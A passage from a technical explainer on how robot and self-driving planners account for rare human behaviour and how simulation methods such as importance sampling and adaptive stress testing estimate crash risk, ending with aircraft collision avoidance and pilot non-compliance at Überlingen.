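The standard rule is to minimise expected cost. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, sets it out for robots in general: add up the costs of every step of a plan, average the total over everything that might happen, and choose the plan with the lowest average. If p is the probability that the child steps out, then for the van:

expected cost = cost of the time taken + p × cost of hitting the child

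Choosing a speed requires putting a dollar value on both delay and the harm of an impact. The values here are assumptions for illustration. A second of delay costs one cent, or $36 an hour, for the occupants and anyone behind them. The car holds its chosen speed for 30 metres, and the limit is 50 km/h. The harm of an impact grows with the square of its speed and is about $5 million at 40 km/h.

Slowing from 50 to 36 km/h then adds 0.9 seconds, worth just under a cent. The rule gives 50 km/h if p is below 1.1 in a billion and 36 km/h if it is above 2.8 in a billion, so an estimate two and a half times higher can change the speed from 50 to 36 km/h. Few estimates are that precise, and a barely measurable change in the rationality coefficient can shift the noisy-rational model's estimate by nearly as much. By the rule of three, a company could show that p is below the lower threshold only after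 about 2.7 billion passes in which no child stepped out.

Underestimating the probability of a rare behaviour can be expensive. Suppose the true probability is one in a million but a learned predictor estimates one in a billion, so the car stays at 50 km/h. This saves less than a cent per pass, at an expected cost in harm of about $4.90.

Conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst given share of outcomes, here called q. With only two possible outcomes, it has a simple form:

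conditional value at risk = cost of the time taken + (p/q, or 1 if that is smaller) × cost of hitting the child

If q is 1 percent and p is below that, the worst 1 percent of passes includes every crash, and uneventful passes make up the rest. A crash therefore counts for 100 times as much as it does in the expected cost, and both thresholds fall by a factor of 100. In effect, the rule allows for an estimate up to 100 times too low. With the faulty predictor above, it slows the car to 36 km/h. But the speed still drops from 50 to 36 km/h as abruptly as before, only at a lower probability. Someone also has to choose q, and driving data can't determine the right value.

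A third rule ignores probability and requires the car to avoid the reachable set, which is every position the person could occupy within a given time. If the person starts at a known point and can move at up to u metres per second, the set after t seconds is a circle of radius u × t. The rule allows a plan only if the car stays outside this growing circle until it has stopped. If the child can appear only at the point 12 metres ahead, the highest speed the rule allows is 36 km/h, however unlikely the child is to appear.

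| Estimated probability that the child steps out | Minimise expected cost | Minimise conditional value at risk (worst 1%) | Guard against the whole reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 36 km/h | 36 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 2 in a billion | 41 km/h | 36 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 1 in a billion | 50 km/h | 36 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 2 in 100 billion | 50 km/h | 41 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 1 in a trillion | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 36 km/h |

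The reassuring results in the last column assume that the child appears when the car is still 12 metres away, but a hidden child could also step out when the car is closer. The car can stop within 5 metres only if it is travelling at 20 km/h or less, and within 1 metre only below 6 km/h. Space between the car and the van helps, because the child needs time to cross it. But if the car passes 1 metre from the van, a child running at 3 m/s covers that metre in a third of a second, before the car has begun to brake. On a narrow street, a car that strictly followed this rule could never pass a parked van.

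### The freezing robot problem

Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a way through exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Bajcsy gives two examples from simulation. In one, a robot car that guarded against everything a neighbouring driver could do made an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre and abandoned its merge into a roundabout. In the other, the only way for a robot to avoid every position a pedestrian might reach was to leave the area.

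Milder forms are more common. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that a self-driving car creeping across a junction has the same problem as a robot stuck in a crowd. It cites an experiment in which a robot's performance fell to a third at crowd densities where it was still moving.

Trautman shows that better forecasts of people's movements are not enough to get a robot through a crowd. They could help, because a forecast that grows less certain with time soon treats every part of the room as possibly occupied. But even a robot that knew exactly where everyone was heading would find no gap in a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder, and would have to go all the way round them. In one cafeteria trial, a robot trying to keep clear of people in this way ran into a wall. The people in the same room passed between one another without trouble because each moved over slightly for the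 others.

Trautman therefore built this cooperation into the forecast. His method starts with a separate forecast for the robot and for each person. It then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for every pair and every moment:

factor = 1 − α × e^(−d/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the margin applies. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls as they approach each other, so combinations in which people nearly collide become improbable. In the most probable combination, everybody usually gives way a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, then takes new observations and recalculates.

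*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, tested cooperative planners in 488 robot runs, out of about 800 attempted, across 6 metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. With nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably influenced the crowd.

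The argument that people will make room for a robot is convincing for crowds, but it assumes that they have noticed the robot. In the cafeteria, people often didn't notice it until the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. A child behind a van has not seen the approaching car, and a car whose planner relies on her cooperation will drive too fast. Some people may also choose not to cooperate once they learn that the machine always gives way.

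### Guarding only against foreseeable behaviour

Human drivers pass parked vans by assuming that other people will stay within reasonable limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at Mobileye, turned this assumption into formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They note that no car can guarantee to avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway has no action that rules one out. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes.

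The best-known formula gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

safe distance = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst within set limits. During the response time the rear car may still be accelerating at up to a, after which it brakes at b or harder. Meanwhile the front car brakes at up to B. The first three terms add up how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last subtracts how far the front car travels. (A negative result counts as zero.)

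Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake at b or harder once its response time is over. If it always does so and the front car never brakes harder than B, the rear car can never hit the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rules, including the version for two cars heading towards each other.

The proof holds only if the cars stay within the assumed limits. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b is 7 m/s². If B, the front car's maximum braking, is set to 8 m/s², the safe distance is 11 metres. If the front car then brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car should have kept 13.4 metres, and in the worst case it hits the front car at about 21 km/h. Setting B to infinity removes this danger but treats every car ahead as if it were already standing still. The safe distance then becomes 23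 metres, more than twice the original gap, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this option because traffic could not flow normally.

The paper sets similar limits for pedestrians. For a person standing in a residential street, it assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², so cars must be able to stay outside a circle of radius 50 centimetres. For someone running at 10 km/h, it gives a distance of about 15 metres, although the same assumptions appear to give about 5 metres.

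The treatment of the parked van is more contentious. The car may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump into its path, so it may pass at 50 km/h unless another rule slows it down. It must brake as soon as it sees the child, but if it brakes correctly and still hits her, it is not responsible under the model. The model determines who is at fault, but the car still hits the child at 40 km/h. A regulator could demand more, because the limits can vary with the place and with who has priority, and the paper gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street.

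### Who sets the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limits, since these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else. So far companies have done most of the work of setting them. In 2022 the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists a minimum set of assumptions a car's safety model must take into account about the reasonably foreseeable movements of other road users. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. It also contains no procedure for checking that a car conforms and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe around each other, according to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026).

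IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment in May 2026 extended the standard to more scenarios and kinds of road user. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers.

Engineers can take the limits from recorded traffic, as *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) does. This makes the limits realistic for ordinary behaviour, but not for the extremes that such recordings rarely contain.

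The main objection is that tail behaviour falls outside such limits, so the proof stops applying in the cases where people are most likely to die. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a crash may follow when someone exceeds a limit. They partly address this with another rule, which requires a car to brake or swerve to avoid danger that someone else has caused, as long as this does not cause another crash. The rule helps when there is still room to act. At 50 km/h, a car 12 metres from the child cannot stop in time, and swerving works only if the next lane is free.

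A car still needs limits on which behaviours it plans for, because without them it could not pass the van. But what counts as foreseeable has to depend on where the car is driving. A list of foreseeable behaviours that left out mid-block crossings would have excused Uber's software in Tempe for ignoring a common behaviour.

### The factory version

Factories apply a simpler form of the same idea. A light curtain or scanner watches the area around a dangerous machine and stops it when someone comes too close. The standard ISO 13855 covers how far away the safeguard must be. Its principle, as Industrial Technology's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains, is that dangerous movement must stop before any part of the body can reach the danger point. In its basic form:

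minimum distance = approach speed × time to detect the person and stop + an allowance for reaching past the sensor

The 2010 edition assumed that a person walks towards the machine at 1.6 m/s. If detecting the person and stopping the machine take half a second, the safeguard must be 0.8 metres away plus the allowance. The current edition, from November 2024, restructured the calculation. It also added a separation distance that changes as a mobile machine moves, for cases where the direction of a person's approach is unknown, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024). Under the robot safety standard ISO 10218, robots that work beside people without a fence can use a similar calculation and slow down or stop as someone approaches.

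A worker who runs at 4 m/s covers 2 metres in that half-second, so rare behaviour can make this limit inadequate too. But in a factory, the employer can train the workers, mark the floor and keep children out, and stopping is usually safer than in a live traffic lane.

### Adjusting the level of caution

A planner can guard against some human actions and ignore others. Bajcsy still uses a reachable set but excludes actions to which the human model assigns a very low probability, for instance below 1 percent. The robot then guards against all the remaining actions, regardless of their relative probabilities. This makes the plan less sensitive to small errors in the model, but it still depends on which actions fall below the threshold. In the earlier pedestrian example, the robot guards against the pedestrian stepping out if the rationality coefficient is 1 but ignores that possibility if the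 coefficient is 3.

*Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that drives more cautiously when it has less data about a situation. It uses several models of how other road users move, each trained on a different random sample of the recorded driving. The planner scores each candidate way of driving under every model and chooses the one whose worst score is highest. The models make similar predictions when data is plentiful, so the car drives normally. With little data, their predictions differ, which lowers the worst scores and leads the planner to choose a cautious candidate. In simulation, this avoided collisions in rare cases without lowering the average speed in typical ones.

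The method works better in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones where somebody does something rare. Recordings may include thousands of parked vans but no child running out from behind one. Every random sample of them would also lack such a child, so the models would all predict that nothing will happen, and the car would not slow down.

### Checking a plan before acting on it

Another approach is to let a complex system propose actions and a simpler one, which engineers can verify, override them. The Simplex architecture is an established design of this kind, in which the simple controller takes over when the complex one puts safety at risk. A related method called shielding removes unsafe actions before a learning system can choose them.

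Developers now apply these ideas to models that reason about a scene in words. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a system that runs in a driving simulator. Twenty times a second, a conventional software planner proposes up to six paths, such as keeping to the lane, moving slightly to one side or stopping. It removes any that pass too close to a person or an obstacle. A reasoning model, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, chooses from the rest. It can slow the car but cannot normally exceed the planner's speed, and a separate rule applies full braking if a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away.

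The reasoning model typically took about 11 seconds to answer, far too long to react to a child. It could still help by recognising a street where children are likely and slowing the car before it reaches the van.

Pal's audit of 36 simulated drives, lasting 33 minutes in all, shows that such a system can behave very differently from its design. A veto meant to block unsafe emergency requests never operated, because other software had already converted the model's requests into approved options. The car spent 23 percent of the time waiting for the model to suggest a way out of a deadlock, and in five of eight deadlocks it received no usable suggestion. The car therefore still had the freezing robot problem, which the system was designed partly to solve. Four of the drives included a collision.

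*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a reasoning model to write notes on the hazards in a scene and how to drive through it. A faster driving model takes in these notes along with the camera images, so the notes influence the path directly rather than being used to choose among paths that other software has checked. On Waymo's long-tail dataset, the system planned better than the recent alternatives it was compared with, but the notes were written in advance, so the test did not include the delay of producing them.

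A check like the one in *Patronus* offers more protection against a bad suggestion, but only from dangers it can detect. Pal's software gets everyone's position from the simulator, whereas a real car may not detect someone hidden behind a van. The software also removes paths based on where people are at that moment, so a child standing three metres to the side of a path would not rule it out, even if she were about to run.

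## Simulating rare behaviour to test a system

Developers cannot wait for a child to run out in front of a test car, so they simulate it. A simulated test combines the driving software with a model of the car and the road, and with a model of how people behave, which determines what everyone else does. The simplest way to estimate the crash probability is to run the test many times and calculate the fraction of runs that end in a crash.

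This is slow when crashes are rare. If the crash probability is c, then n runs produce about nc crashes, and chance typically moves that count up or down by √(nc). Dividing the second number by the first gives the relative error:

relative error = 1/√(nc)

Estimating the probability c of a crash with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 crashes, or 100/c runs. For a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million runs. For one in a billion, it is 100 billion, as Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo*. If each run takes a second, 100 million runs take one computer just over three years, and the developers have to start again whenever they change the software.

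### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare behaviour common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability that people behave in a particular way, x, in ordinary traffic, and q(x) the probability that they do so in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the behaviour leads to a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is the sum of f(x)p(x) over all behaviours, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

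crash probability = sum of f(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) when the runs come from q. So each crash counts for its weight instead of for 1:

weight = p(x)/q(x)

estimate = total weight of the runs that crashed ÷ number of runs

Suppose a pedestrian steps out once in 100,000 passes and the car hits one in ten of those who do, so the probability of a crash is one in a million per pass. A developer makes the pedestrian step out in half of all simulated runs and corrects for this by giving each of those runs a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 pedestrians step out and the car hits about 100. The estimate is 100 × 0.00002 ÷ 2,000, which is one in a million, with a relative error of about 10 percent. Plain simulation would need 50,000 times as many runs to reach the same error.

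The estimate is right on average as long as the test gives some chance to every behaviour that can cause a crash, but a single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose cyclists also swerve into the car's path once in 100,000 passes, and the car hits one in ten of those who swerve, so the true crash probability is two in a million. The developer has not thought of cyclists and leaves their swerving at its natural rate. Almost every test of 2,000 runs will then contain no cyclist crash and give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true figure, with an apparent error of 10 percent. About one test in 1,000 will include a cyclist crash with a weight of 2, and its estimate will be 500 times too high.

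A common diagnostic is the effective number of runs:

effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

Owen gives an example in which it works, estimating the probability that a ten-step software project takes more than 70 days. Making every step four times as long on average gave an effective number of only 4.9 out of 10,000 runs, because one run carried 43 percent of the weight. Lengthening only the four steps that normally determine the finishing date worked much better, and 200,000 runs gave a standard error of about 1 percent. In the cyclist example, however, the effective number would be a healthy 1,000 out of 2,000.

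Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that tests of AI systems can underestimate danger in this way without any diagnostic revealing it. They train a neural network to learn which conditions cause failures, and use it to build a sampler that gives a statistically guaranteed bound on the probability of failure. A bound is less informative than an estimate but safer to rely on. Owen's remedy is to mix several sampling distributions, one for each known way of failing, and to draw some runs from ordinary traffic. If a tenth of the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10, but the tests can still miss a failure that nobody has thought of.

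### Testing a whole driving system

Earlier researchers had applied importance sampling to simple lane changes and car-following. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested complete driving systems, including one that steered using rendered camera images. The car drove on about 2 km of simulated Californian freeway with five other vehicles, which were controlled by neural networks trained to imitate recorded traffic.

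O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find a good sampling distribution. The method simulates a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous ones, such as the 1 percent with the lowest time to collision, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. Under the learned distribution, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20 percent faster.

Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. O'Kelly and colleagues put the speed-up over road testing at 10 to 300 times the number of processors, which includes the gain from running simulations in parallel. Precision improved less. For a system that relied mainly on lidar, the rarest event they measured occurred about once in 80,000 runs. With 100,000 runs each, the standard error was 71 percent of the estimate for plain simulation and 45 percent for importance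 sampling. This comparison excludes the additional 500,000 runs used to learn the sampling distribution. The method had to adjust about 500 numbers at once, and the researchers also kept the distribution close to ordinary driving.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to fix a car may care more about how it crashes than how often. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed a method for aircraft collision warnings that searches for the most probable sequence of events ending in a failure. The method looks for probable failures because a search can almost always find some failure, including ones no driver could avoid, such as a crash with an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment.

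The search uses reinforcement learning. At each step, a program chooses what the simulated people do and how far the sensors err, and it receives the following rewards:

- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of what it chose
- at the end, a bonus if the system failed
- at the end, a penalty if the system did not fail, equal to the distance by which it missed failing

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so once the program has found a failure, it earns more by finding a likelier one.

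Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure scenario and doesn't estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose a car can crash in one way with a probability of one in a million, and in 10,000 other ways with a probability of one in ten million each. Adaptive stress testing looks for the first way, which accounts for only 0.1 percent of the crashes. Importance sampling, done well, would estimate the total probability of a crash, about one in a thousand.

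*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The car's software had a deliberate flaw: it ignored anyone who had not yet entered the road. In one of three set-ups, the search exposed the flaw by having a pedestrian walk briskly off the kerb. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. Koren and colleagues concluded that those two crashes were the pedestrian's fault and gave the designer no idea what to improve.

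### Teaching simulated drivers when to misbehave

Importance sampling becomes harder as tests grow longer and involve more people, because a crash then depends on many decisions. A neural network could learn which of those decisions to change, but its training runs into the curse of rarity, since so few tests end in a crash. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a four-step method for getting around this problem.

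1. **Model ordinary traffic.** Using large recordings of driving in Michigan, the researchers built a model that gives each surrounding driver a probability for each of 33 actions every tenth of a second. The actions are 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side.
2. **Remove uncritical moments.** A moment is uncritical if nothing the surrounding drivers do in it affects the chance of a crash. The software identifies such moments approximately, by estimating the risk of a crash within the next second. It deletes them from the training data and joins up the rest, so the outcome of a run feeds back directly to the decisions that mattered.
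3. **Learn when to misbehave.** At each critical moment, the network sets the probability that the most threatening driver makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Everyone else drives normally. Training penalises each crash according to its weight, because large weights make the estimate scatter. The network reduces them by making the likelier crashes happen often.
4. **Weight the crashes.** The weight of a run is the product, over all its steps, of the natural probability of each action divided by the probability used in the test. A cut-in that naturally happens once in 10,000 such moments, but that the network orders half the time, contributes a factor of 0.0002.

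In a preliminary experiment aimed only at causing crashes, the second step removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. A network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all of them made no progress.

If the training runs in the third step follow the network's current choices, a type of crash that the network has missed never appears, and the final estimate is too low. Feng and colleagues therefore collected their training data with a fixed 1 percent chance of a dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment.

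In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 3 runs per 1,000 with the trained drivers, roughly 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the crash rate, mix of crash types, impact speeds and near misses all matched those from ordinary traffic. The table shows how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, at 90 percent confidence for the basic test.

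| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained drivers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the last two tests, the researchers drove a real Lincoln on two Michigan test tracks. According to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the surrounding traffic was virtual, so the car could "crash" without hitting anything. A simulator tracked the car's position and sent it the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio. This tested the car's decisions under real steering and braking, but not its ability to detect other vehicles with its own sensors.

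The researchers achieved the 100,000-fold speed-up on the tracks with simplified models of human driving, because the detailed traffic model would have required about 10,000 laps. The track results therefore give the car's crash rate among those simplified drivers. A 1,000- to 2,000-fold speed-up is the better guide to what the method achieves with traffic fitted to recordings. The experiments also covered only vehicles, and a pedestrian can move in many more ways than a simulated driver, which has 33 possible actions.

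### Generated scenes

In all these tests, someone had to program the roads, the vehicles and what people could do. A generative world model is a neural network, trained largely on video, that produces the images a car's cameras would record next, based on the earlier images and how the car is driving. Developers connect it to the driving software, so that when the car brakes, the generated scene changes accordingly.

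In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that simulates driving scenes. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can generate events that no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo's examples include a vehicle driving the wrong way, a reckless driver leaving the road and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model generates lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene with a written instruction, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the car behaving differently, for instance to check whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

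Other companies have built similar tools. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) generates both common and rare driving scenes on request. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that runs in real time with Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 driving model and can generate unpredictable pedestrians. *CrashDojo* (2026) generates tests based on real accidents.

There is little published evidence that these models make cars safer. Waymo gave no safety figures when it announced its model. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), whose model can generate scenes with tigers and horses on the road, reports better scores than its rivals on a measure of how closely generated video resembles real video. In November, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) described feeding generated scenes to Xiaomi's own driving software, but it again compared the model with rivals on video quality.

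Wayve has come closer to measuring a benefit. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says that its newer GAIA-3 model cut the share of synthetic tests it had to reject to a fifth, and that early results in simulation closely match those from real driving. The lower rejection rate shows only that more of the generated tests are usable. The match with real driving would be valuable if it holds for dangerous encounters as well as ordinary ones.

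A convincing video also doesn't show how often its events happen. Without the scene's natural probability, developers cannot calculate a weight for it, so they can learn whether the car handles a wrong-way driver but not how much such drivers add to its crash rate. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that "generability is not credibility", and that anyone who trains a model on extra rare events has to recalibrate its probabilities afterwards.

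### Would a real person do that?

A program rewarded for causing crashes may make simulated people do things that no real person does. O'Kelly and colleagues guarded against this by limiting how far the sampling distribution could change the imitation drivers. Earlier researchers had compared drivers of the same kind with real traffic on speeds, lane changes, hard braking and collisions. Such comparisons can expose a bad model, but they mostly test ordinary driving. The simulated traffic in Leeds had realistic near misses but crashed at an implausible rate at one junction.

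Feng and colleagues compared two simulations that use the same model of ordinary traffic, so their results show that the weighting works, but not that real people drive like the simulated drivers.

Adaptive stress testing favours likely behaviour, but this check is only as good as the model that supplies the probabilities. In Koren and colleagues' experiment, pedestrians on average kept walking at the same speed and in the same direction, with random changes that followed a Gaussian distribution, whether or not a car was coming. The crash rated most likely was therefore the most likely one for a person who ignores traffic. The researchers left a more realistic pedestrian model for later work.

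Even a realistic crash may be one that no driver could have avoided. Koren and colleagues propose counting only crashes for which the car was responsible, using formal rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. O'Kelly and colleagues object that no set of rules can settle blame in every case. They ask whether a car is "correct" to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. They prefer to count every dangerous event and weight it by its probability.

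An estimate of how often people will be hurt has to include unavoidable crashes, but engineers deciding what to fix need to set them aside. They can do this without assigning blame by putting a reference driver, a model of an attentive and competent human, in the same situation. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the car should have avoided it too. Lee and colleagues developed a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for failures in one system that a second system avoids. They used it to compare aircraft warning systems, but with a reference driver as the second system, the same method could search directly for avoidable crashes.

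The result depends on when the reference driver takes over. In the parked-van example, a driver who took over as the child stepped out would be too late to stop, but one who took over two streets earlier might already have slowed down.

### When the human model has the wrong tail

An "unbiased" estimate from importance sampling agrees, on average, with what plain simulation would give using the same human model, but it can still be far from the real crash rate. In the first pedestrian example, suppose people actually step out once in 10,000 passes instead of once in 100,000. The test would still give a crash probability of one in a million, with a statistical error of 10 percent, when the true probability is one in 100,000. More runs would reduce the statistical error without bringing the estimate closer to the true probability.

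This kind of error is easy to correct once someone discovers it. The car hits one in ten of the pedestrians who step out, however often they do so, so only the weights need to change. Owen describes reusing old runs with new weights, and here the developers would multiply each crash's weight by ten. It is therefore useful to report how often people do something dangerous separately from how often the car fails when they do.

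Reweighting cannot help with behaviour that the simulated people never show. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how much this matters in a simple case, where a disaster occurs if the sum of many independent random quantities is too high. They examined the effect of cutting off each quantity in the model near the largest value in the data.

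How much it matters if a model leaves out extreme values depends on the tail of the distribution. When the tail is light, as in a Gaussian, disaster usually comes from many quantities each being somewhat high, as when several drivers each brake slightly late, so leaving out the extremes makes little difference. When the tail is heavy, disaster usually comes from a single enormous value, such as a driver's six-second glance at a phone, and a model that cuts off such values can miss almost the entire probability of disaster. If the longest glance in the recordings lasted three seconds, a model limited to recorded glances would never produce a crash caused by a six-second one.

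Huang and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, a standard way of measuring uncertainty that repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data. It greatly understated the uncertainty when tails were heavy, even when the number of observations approached the inverse of the probability they wanted to estimate (nearly a million observations for a one-in-a-million event). Fitting the tail with extreme value theory helped somewhat but could introduce its own bias. More usefully, researchers could estimate how heavy the tail is to identify cases where the uncertainty was understated and they needed more data.

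Recorded driving appears to have heavy tails, if the shifted power law is right, so developers should expect the harder case. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most useful when the model of ordinary traffic is accurate. They argue that it can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently when the model is wrong, which is true as long as the simulated people can behave in the ways that produce those scenarios. Engineers can use the scenarios to see what to fix, even if nobody knows how often they will happen.

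## Aircraft collision avoidance and pilots who do not comply

Airliners carry a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close, but pilots do not always follow its instructions. Engineers have measured how pilots respond, built a model from those measurements, and used it to design and test a replacement system. Aviation is one of the few fields in which rare human behaviour has been taken into account at all of these steps.

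The older system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Congress required it on large airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains how it works. Once a second, TCAS sends out a radio signal, and nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate the other aircraft's distance, then extends both flight paths in straight lines. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, it announces "traffic, traffic". If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb", 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The pilots carry out the instruction by hand. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one instructs its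 crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were on a collision course at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS units. Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

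| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot starts to descend | TCAS: "descend"; the crew comply about two seconds later |
| 33 | Copilot points out the instruction to climb; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
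| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew tell the controller about their TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the descent continues | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died. The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction after TCAS had told them to climb. It also found that the international and national TCAS rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Swiss air traffic company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested.

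TCAS could have reversed its instructions, sending the Boeing up and the Tupolev down. But the Tupolev's unit was responsible for triggering a reversal, and it predicted that aircraft's path by assuming the crew were climbing as instructed. On that assumption, the aircraft would miss each other, so until the last few seconds the unit's logic did not call for a reversal. Kuchar and Drumm add that the Boeing's unit would probably not have reversed either, because the rules required a vertical gap of at least 100 feet and the two aircraft were descending almost level with each other.

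EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, already knew that pilots sometimes disobeyed advisories and was preparing a safety bulletin on the problem when the Überlingen collision happened. Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, described five earlier events in which poor responses to advisories had reduced safety, including one where a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. After the collision, researchers identified ten events, including Überlingen, in which a pilot flew opposite to the advisory, TCAS did not reverse the advisory, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. EUROCONTROL estimated that such situations arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and could be expected to cause a collision there every four years.

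Researchers funded by EUROCONTROL proposed that TCAS check whether an aircraft was moving as instructed, and that it drop the 100-foot rule. With both changes, TCAS would have reversed its advisories at Überlingen.

### How pilots respond

TCAS chooses an advisory by assuming a standard response, in which the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards or downwards at 0.25 g, usually until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. Reaching that rate from level flight takes another 3.1 seconds. A pilot who responds this way to a climb advisory gains about 460 feet in the 25 seconds after it is issued. One who takes 10 seconds to respond gains only about 335 feet, and one who does not respond stays level.

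Kuchar and Drumm compared this assumption with radar records of climb advisories around Boston in 2005 and 2006. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* ("RA" is short for resolution advisory), Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) did the same for a year of European flights, analysing 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. The European rows do not add up to 100 percent because some responses were excessive.

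| Advisories | As required | Too weak or too late | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, climb | 13% | 63% | 24% |
| Europe, climb, after 8 seconds | 22% | 58% | 18% |
| Europe, all types assessed, after 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | 34% |

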